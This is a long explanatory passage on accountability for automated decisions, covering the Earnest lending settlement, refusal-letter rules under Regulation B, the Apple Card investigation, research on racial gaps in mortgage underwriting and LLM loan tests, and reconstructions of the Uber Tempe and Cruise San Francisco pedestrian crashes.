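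The state alleges that Earnest's Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or given worse terms. But the state published no approval rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was or how many people it affected.

A lender could defend the input by arguing that it predicts default, which is plausible because graduates of some colleges have worse job prospects. But people who refinance a student loan have usually left college and often have a salary and a repayment record, which should make the college's average less informative. According to the state, Earnest had no firm procedure for determining whether the variables it chose were predictive. In Barocas and Selbst's terms, the scorecard may have been "not good enough" rather than "too good".

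Anyone with access to the scorecard could see that it included the college's default rate and how much that rate counted, so technical opacity was not the problem with this input. Applicants had no such access, and the state says nobody at the company tested the models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met its fair lending policy, but the officer never received one.

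Testing is harder for a lender than for an employer because federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Analysts usually estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which is imprecise for individuals but can reveal a large gap between groups. Earnest could also have made a rough check without applicant data. The government publishes colleges' default rates and racial make-up, so an analyst could have seen whether the two were related before the scorecard went into use.

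Newer inputs raise similar concerns. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### What a refusal letter must say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal law, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to provide an adverse action notice with specific reasons when it refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, set out the requirements in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022).

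Under Regulation B, the notice must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the official example, "age of automobile". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

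The notice is meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they will have to explain their decisions, and to let people correct mistakes or improve their credit. Earnest's notices could fail at both. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational inputs the models used, such as the default rate, the college's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

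Someone refused because of their college could therefore have received a letter blaming something else, such as their debts, and spent a year paying those off without addressing the real reason for the refusal. A truthful letter would have cited the default rate at the applicant's college. It would not have mentioned race, but the reason is strange enough that somebody might well have complained.

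Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application. Neither the employee nor the applicant had any insight into the underwriting model's decision.

### How lenders calculate the reasons

Even with a readable scorecard, the principal reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Regulation B's official commentary accepts comparisons with all applicants or with those who only just pass. Suppose a scorecard has two factors and a passing score of 60:

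| | Credit history | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| Average of those who just pass | 32 | 29 | 61 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 10 points behind on credit history and 3 behind on debts, so the main reason for the denial is credit history. Compared with people who just pass, they are 2 points behind on credit history and 5 behind on debts, so the main reason is debts. Both answers are correct. With only two factors, a lender could list both, but with dozens, the choice of comparison can determine which ones appear in the denial letter.

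The applicant may care more about what to change. This person needs six more points. Paying off a loan might earn those points within months, while building a longer credit history takes years.

A complex model has no table of points to consult. The same debt might barely affect one applicant's score but lead to another's rejection, depending on their income, savings and recent borrowing. Lenders can use a feature-attribution method such as SHAP to estimate how much each input lowered the score, then translate the few that lowered it most into standard phrases.

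The sorting depends on how the lender groups the inputs. A model might have five inputs that measure debt in slightly different ways, each lowering an applicant's score by 0.04, and four unrelated inputs that each lower it by 0.05. If the letter listed the four most harmful inputs, it would not mention debt, even though debt lowered the score by 0.20 in total. If the lender added up related inputs first, debt would head the list.

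Some real models have far more inputs than this. *CFS Bites of the Month*, the law firm Hudson Cook's review of 2025, describes a CFPB examination of car lenders whose scoring models used more than 1,000 inputs. Examiners found that lenders had not validated the accuracy of their method for selecting reasons.

The CFPB's 2022 circular warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. It added that this may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. As a partial check, a lender can change the factor named in the denial letter, run the model again and see whether the score rises. This can catch a stated reason that had no effect, but it cannot show which of several real influences counts as the principal one.

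The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and to be able to validate every reason on every notice. The first requirement resembles Rudin's proposal for high-stakes decisions. The drop-down menu shows why the second is also needed, since a lender can fully understand its scorecard and still send out the wrong reason.

### What Earnest agreed to change

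Earnest may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank, or automatically refuse applicants because they lack a green card. It must test its models and knockout rules every year for compliance with fair lending laws and keep an inventory of the data and parameters behind each model. For each application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it and the outcome, including any later default.

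With those records, an analyst could check whether an input disadvantages a group and whether it predicts default, at least among people who received loans. The records would also show when an underwriter departed from the model. Earnest must report to the state for several years, but the state cannot disclose the company's confidential information, so applicants may not learn what the tests find.

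The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the Attorney General decides how to use it. It may go to consumers, but the settlement does not guarantee any payment to people Earnest refused. The state announced the settlement almost eight years after Earnest dropped the default rate from its scorecard.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's second circular on the subject, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), addressed lenders that use AI but pick their reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms. It told them not to rely on the checklist if its reasons were inaccurate or too vague, which is much the same problem as with Earnest's menu.

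The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. "The law is still the law," said Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, in a statement. The group argues that lawyers can still cite the circulars for their reasoning.

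A third circular probably does not exist. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, telling lenders that complex models do not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. But that description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, and the CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no such circular. The list is incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence. A stronger reason for doubt is that the CFPB also withdrew the document that set up its system of circulars. Lenders should not rely on the reported circular, but they do have a duty to give accurate reasons.

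### What remains of disparate impact in lending

The CFPB has retreated much further from disparate impact. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), it had already responded to executive orders by dropping the doctrine from supervision and enforcement, closing investigations that relied on it and ending related enforcement orders. On April 22, 2026, it published an amendment to Regulation B that took effect on July 21.

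Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the main changes. The amendment removes all references to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give specific reasons remains, and intentional discrimination is still illegal under ECOA.

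Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has interpreted ECOA as not allowing disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, so a private claim under ECOA might still succeed. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, which gives mortgage applicants another route, but that law does not cover student loans.

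Federal policy on immigration status has also shifted. In January 2026 the CFPB and the Justice Department withdrew a 2023 statement on how ECOA applies when lenders consider immigration status (CFPB, *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, 2026). In June, the CFPB said in another statement that lenders may have to consider immigration status when they assess whether someone can repay a mortgage or certain kinds of open-ended credit, particularly if deportation could disrupt the person's income. Earnest's rule, by contrast, refused people without assessing their ability to repay.

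Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) reports consumer groups' objection that outcome statistics may be the only way to detect bias when lenders keep their algorithms secret. The Earnest case supports this point, since even an accurate refusal letter explains only one decision.

States can still look for such patterns. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with their own strict anti-discrimination rules, and predicts that state attorneys general or consumer groups will sue over the amendment. Colorado has adopted AI rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

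The Massachusetts case would be harder to bring in the same form today, because part of it treated a violation of ECOA as a violation of the state's consumer protection law. But the state also argued that it was an unfair practice in its own right to use the default rate, or to deploy models without taking reasonable steps to guard against discrimination. Neither argument depends on how the CFPB reads ECOA.

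## Apple Card and the measured effects of algorithmic lending

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of property acquired during marriage. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and Hansson blamed sex discrimination by a "black box" algorithm. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. "I got 10x the credit limit," he wrote, as quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

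Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. A bank has good reason to end a public dispute whatever caused it, so the increases were not necessarily an admission of fault. The women had no legal right to an explanation. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, as Earnest had to, but not when they approve an application with a low limit.

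### The New York investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the complaints and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

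The Department analysed these data by regression, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups remains after allowing for other differences. A simplified version for credit limits would be:

limit = *a* + *b* × (credit score) + *c* × (income) + *d* × (debts) + *g* × (woman)

The last variable is 1 for women and 0 for men, so *g* is the difference in dollars between a woman and a man with the same score, income and debts. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, which corresponds to a *g* close to zero. It found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

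At the Department's request, Goldman also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. The reasons, all lawful, included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit, but their credit files often differed. For example, only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one.

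Suppose a bank starts everyone with a $2,000 credit limit, then adds $6,000 for a mortgage in good standing and $1,000 for each existing card. A husband with the mortgage in his name and three cards gets a limit of $11,000, while his wife, with one card and no mortgage in her name, gets $3,000. The formula uses neither the applicant's sex nor whether the couple shares a bank account.

The Department did criticise how Goldman and Apple treated their customers. Goldman could explain its decisions to a regulator but had not explained them to the people affected, and it made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their limits. The Department thought the bank had rushed to meet a launch date and was unprepared for a complex model to produce surprising results. Goldman dropped the waiting period in November 2019. In June 2020 the companies started a programme that gives some refused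 applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debts, that will lead to approval if completed. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

Hansson's suspicion was reasonable, but an unexplained decision is not in itself evidence of bias, since the agent would have been just as unable to explain a fair model. Even an accurate explanation would not have settled the matter. Goldman could have truthfully told a woman that she had few accounts in her own name and still have given women lower limits than men with identical files, which only data on many applicants could rule out.

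The investigation was less conclusive about disparate impact. A regression that compares women and men with the same credit characteristics treats those characteristics as legitimate. Suppose a formula adds $6,000 to the credit limit of anyone with a mortgage in their name. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have one, men's limits would average $1,200 more for that reason alone, but the regression would still find no difference between men and women with the same characteristics. The Department published no average limits or approval rates by sex, so outsiders can't tell how large the overall gap was. It acknowledged that lawful inputs can carry past discrimination into current credit scores. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders typically required a woman to find a male co-signer.

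### Why a gap remains when software ignores race

Mortgages offer much better evidence on race, because US lenders must report applicants' race to the government. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential versions of these reports to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each application through one of three automated underwriting systems. Two belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages.

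These systems predict whether an applicant will default, using information such as credit history, savings and debts. They are not allowed to use race, or a proxy for it such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The software recommends a decision, and an underwriter at the lender makes the final one.

Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white ones, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The gap would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed the software. The software had no data on race, but Black applicants on average had credit scores about 40 points lower, had lower incomes, and wanted to borrow more relative to the value of the home.

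Removing race from a model therefore guarantees only that it will treat two people with identical files the same way. Files may still differ because of discrimination elsewhere, for instance if an employer's bias leaves someone with a lower income and a record of late payments. Unlike the college default rate in Earnest's scorecard, most of these inputs are plainly relevant to whether someone can repay, so a lender could not drop them without making its predictions worse.

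### What happens when the predictions improve

Better predictions of default do not necessarily narrow racial and ethnic gaps in lending. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on US mortgages to compare traditional models for predicting default with machine learning. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the newer models.

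They distinguish two ways this could happen. One is what they call triangulation, where a model combines permitted inputs to infer something it is not allowed to use, such as race. The other is flexibility, where the model captures more complicated relationships between the permitted inputs and default. Flexibility accounted for most of the effect.

A more flexible model can widen the gap in predicted risk between racial groups without any hidden use of race. For example, an old model might give everyone with a certain credit score a 10 percent risk of default. A new model that also uses card balances might separate borrowers with steady balances, whose risk is 6 percent, from those with erratic balances, whose risk is 14 percent. If 60 percent of the white borrowers and 40 percent of the Black borrowers have steady balances, the average predicted risk falls to 9.2 percent for white borrowers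 and rises to 10.8 percent for Black borrowers. The new model is more accurate, but it creates a gap between two groups that the old model scored the same.

The effect on borrowers also depends on whether a lender uses the prediction to approve loans or to price them. In Fuster and colleagues' simulated credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that better models could slightly reduce the gap in refusal rates. These findings are compatible because a lender may approve more people when it can charge riskier borrowers more. However, a simulation cannot show how real lenders would behave.

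### Thin credit files

A model can also be less accurate for one group than for another. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their incomes and mortgages, and estimated race from names and addresses. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would default.

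Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at the applicants' other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, and counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind within two years. By this measure, the score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

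A lender that knows a score is unreliable should give it less weight. If applicants' true creditworthiness averages *m*, and an applicant's score is *s*, the lender's best estimate is:

estimate = *m* + *w* (*s* − *m*), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance of true creditworthiness and *N* is the variance of the noise in the score. Suppose that *m* is 50, *V* is 100 and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 65. For a group whose scores have a typical error of 5 points, *N* is 25 and *w* is 0.8, so an applicant who scores 75 gets an estimate of 70 and a loan. With a typical error of 11 points, *N* is 121 and *w* is 0.45, so the same score gives an estimate of about 61 and the lender refuses the loan.

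An applicant with a short credit file may be just as creditworthy as one with a longer file but has no way to prove it. A lender can see that the file is short and give its noisier score less weight, without knowing the applicant's race. This can also help some weak applicants, because their low scores count for less.

The figures of 5 and 11 points in the example match Blattner and Nelson's estimate that minority applicants' scores are 2.2 times as noisy as other applicants' scores. When they simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for both groups, the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been wrong to refuse even on purely financial grounds.

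To test whether a better model would solve the problem, they also used the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants to build several models, some with more than 200 inputs. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight in the training data reduced the difference in accuracy much. The problem lay mainly in the credit files. About half of the difference came from what the files contained, such as few accounts, a short history or only one type of loan. The rest may reflect gaps in what lenders report, or defaults that are harder to predict, for example because people's incomes are less stable.

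The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, usually do not report repayment to credit bureaus, although unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports. Borrowers can therefore damage their credit records by defaulting, but usually cannot improve them by repaying. People who are refused by mainstream lenders have few other ways to build a record, so the next lender also sees little credit history.

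Even a refusal letter that accurately stated the reasons would do little about this, because an applicant cannot lengthen a credit history quickly. Additional relevant information would help sooner. Goldman let some Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices, but stopped after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

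### Less discriminatory alternatives

If removing race leaves a gap, a lender might consider putting race back in. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) examines what this would do at a large US fintech company that lends mainly online. The study compares the profits on about 80,000 personal loans. Lower profits from one group suggest that the company offered that group better terms than its risk justified.

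One company's loans to Black borrowers and to men made less money than its loans to other groups. Its model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Because the model ignored sex and race, women got worse terms than their risk justified, and Black borrowers got better ones. Including both traits would correct the errors, but it would be disparate treatment and would give Black borrowers worse terms. The results cover only this company and exclude applicants it refused.

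This result and Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group hardly help seem to conflict because the studies measure different errors. If a model overestimates every woman's risk by 2 percentage points, it still ranks the women correctly, so its AUC among them is unaffected. Knowing the borrower's sex fixes that kind of error but cannot supply information that a thin file lacks.

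Another option is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the current one but produces a smaller gap between groups. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender that could have used such a model may be liable even if its own model predicts default well. To find one, analysts train many versions of a model, leaving out an input or changing a setting each time, and compare their accuracy and impact ratios. The results might look like this:

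| Hypothetical model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Current model without one input | 0.798 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Model with only five inputs | 0.740 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

The second model is a strong candidate because it approves more Black applicants with almost no loss of accuracy. The lender could argue that the third does not meet its needs because it would lead to many more bad loans. Cases between these two are harder to decide, since no formula determines how much accuracy a lender has to give up.

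The analysts need to know or estimate each applicant's race to fill in the last two columns, but none of the models has to use race as an input. Searching for a less discriminatory alternative also requires the lender's data and the ability to retrain its model. A rejected applicant who would benefit from such an alternative has neither, so they can't show that one exists.

Choosing a measure of fairness is also difficult. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that machine learning can encode many versions of unfairness. A lender might conclude that its model was unfair to Black applicants if it looked only at approval rates, but that the model favoured them if it looked only at profits, as the fintech study did. Approval rates show who gets credit, but profits or default rates are better evidence of whether the lender judged risk correctly.

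Lenders have been under less federal pressure to search for alternatives since the CFPB amended Regulation B. Some laws still apply, and lenders also have a financial reason to search, because they lose money when a model wrongly refuses good borrowers.

### Asking language models to underwrite mortgages

Using a chatbot to underwrite loans is very different from using a model that a lender has fitted to its own repayment records. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Donald Bowen and three colleagues at Lehigh University and Babson College. The experiment was a paired test like those done with résumés, but it used data from real loan applications and varied the applicant's credit score as well as race.

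*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that leading commercial models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

The remedy may be fragile, as similar instructions were in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. But it may be unnecessary for newer models, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gaps in tests that included loan applications.

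These experiments tested chatbots rather than lenders. Bowen and colleagues deliberately varied the applicant's race to measure its effect on the chatbots' responses, whereas the statistical models that screen most US mortgages never receive that information. The results are a good reason to test a general-purpose chatbot before giving it a loan file, but they are not evidence that any applicant was denied a mortgage this way.

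### Software compared with loan officers

Judging how much harm lending software adds requires comparing it with the people who would otherwise decide. Bhutta and colleagues could compare the two on the same applications because lenders often depart from the software's recommendation. Lenders were stricter than the software with every racial group, and among applicants with the same recommendation, they refused Black applicants 4.3 percentage points more often than white applicants.

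Part of this gap arose because lenders set their own limits on credit scores, debts and loan sizes. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, refusal rates were 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for comparable white applicants, 1.4 points higher for Asian applicants and 1 point higher for Hispanic applicants. Lenders were more likely to overrule approvals for minority applicants and rejections for white applicants.

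The researchers think at least some of this apparent human bias reflects information missing from their data, such as an applicant's savings. Their best evidence is that the software, which had no data on race, was 1.5 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants than white applicants who looked identical in the researchers' data. The two groups must therefore have differed in some way the researchers could not observe. They also found that lenders who were strict with white applicants had larger unexplained racial gaps, while the most lenient lenders had almost none.

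The argument is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software treated them almost exactly like similar white applicants, yet lenders refused them more often. Incomplete paperwork could explain this, since underwriters check documents that the software doesn't. But loan officers help applicants complete their paperwork and may not help everyone equally.

Even if discrimination explained the whole remaining gap, there would be much less of it than there used to be. A study from the early 1990s, led by the economist Alicia Munnell, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Automated underwriting spread between the two studies, but lenders also became more careful to comply with fair lending law, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the decline to compliance. They found no clear evidence that the gap was smaller at fintech lenders, whose customers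 never meet a loan officer.

The evidence on prices is also mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so they have little reason to charge one borrower more than another of equal risk. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total.

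The difference persisted at fintech lenders, which suggests that loan officers' prejudice was not the only cause. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders. It was smaller at fintech lenders on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Software may reproduce the difference if it sets higher prices for people who are less likely to compare offers.

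The cost to each borrower is probably small. Some economists argue that comparing rates alone may exaggerate the difference, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate. Using data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, which add $1 or $2 a month to the payments on a $200,000 loan. Bartlett's team found much larger gaps in refusals, of 7 to 10 percentage points, which Bhutta and colleagues explain by noting that the estimate did not account for credit scores.

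Automation helped most clearly in the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided US businesses with relief loans during the pandemic. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their loan processing. The government guaranteed these loans, so banks had little need to predict who would repay. Software could replace staff discretion without using the credit histories that disadvantage Black applicants elsewhere.

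On balance, these studies give little reason to think that US lending software treats minority applicants worse than loan officers do, and some reason to think it treats them slightly better. Most of the gap in refusals comes from differences in credit files that count against applicants whether software or a loan officer decides. But these are averages, and a particular lender can do much worse. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 4 points or more at no fewer than ten of the 100 largest mortgage lenders, and applicants cannot know which lenders those are.

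## Two driverless-car crashes: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Someone who is refused a loan may never learn whether software treated them unfairly. A car crash, by contrast, is obvious, and an automated car usually records what its sensors detected and how its software responded. After the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, which both involved pedestrians, investigators used these records to reconstruct the cars' behaviour to within a fraction of a second.

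On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

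### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo SUV with a modular driving system, in which separate components detect objects, predict their paths and plan the car's movements. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based on its earlier positions and on a "goal" typical of its type. For instance, the goal for a vehicle in a lane was to keep travelling along that lane.

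The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
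| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; one-second delay begins |
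| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, early enough to stop with gentle braking. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate her speed and direction.

Suppose that a person is 16 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 12 feet from it. They are approaching at 4 feet per second, so they will enter the lane in three more seconds. If the software changes the person's label between the two readings, it loses the first one. It then can't calculate a speed from the one position it has left, so it predicts that the person will stay 12 feet away.

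When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, the software still predicted the wrong path because of the goal it assumed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people outside a crosswalk, but NTSB notes that it could still predict that they would cross, based on their observed speed, if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

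### What engineers had written in

Object recognition typically relies on machine learning, and the unstable labels were a failure of recognition. The NTSB's only explanation for them is that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The logs show which label the software assigned at each moment, but not what in the sensor data led to it.

Most of the other failures came from rules that engineers had chosen. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary, and assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Engineers could have changed these rules without understanding why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle". After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history whenever its label changed.

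Engineers had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking too abruptly, the software waited one second before acting. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator that it had begun. If the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it was designed to slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

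A car moving at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Slowing at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that the car could have slowed at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at much less than 39 mph.

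Removing the delay alone would have helped very little, because Uber's software could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second. The car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. The earlier errors mattered much more. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, braking at about 4 m/s², well within the software's limits, would have been enough to stop the car in time.

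The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

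### The operator and the company

The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to records from a streaming service, her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. A camera facing her recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

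She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators flagged unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The logs helped to explain both the human failure and the software's.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. People who spend long periods watching a machine that usually works become inattentive, a problem closely related to automation bias. Yet in late 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the camera footage for distracted operators.

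While the car was moving, the tablet displayed its route and movement, so the operator could not see that the software kept changing how it classified an object ahead. A warning might have made her look up, but a full explanation would have been useless because she had only a few seconds to act.

Testing the software with someone pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed the danger to Uber's engineers without an explanation of the classifier. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In a simulation that Uber ran after changing the software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

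### Why the Cruise robotaxi lost track of the woman

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the San Francisco crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services.

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and then drove off. The robotaxi had tracked her and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its route planning did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that she might end up in its lane. Over the next two and a half seconds, it sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

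She landed in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

Exponent's figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent says it might not have. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been just early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software that braked within about two seconds of the first collision would have stopped in time. A computer could have reacted that quickly, though few human drivers would have.

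The dragging had a different cause. As the woman tumbled over the Nissan, the software identified her only intermittently. It last did so correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. By then she was lying on the road, largely hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision detector relied on. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane.

The collision detector used the object's last tracked position to work out where the car had been hit. That position was wrong, so the software registered a side collision, although the woman was in front of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious side collision.

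The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat this as a place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

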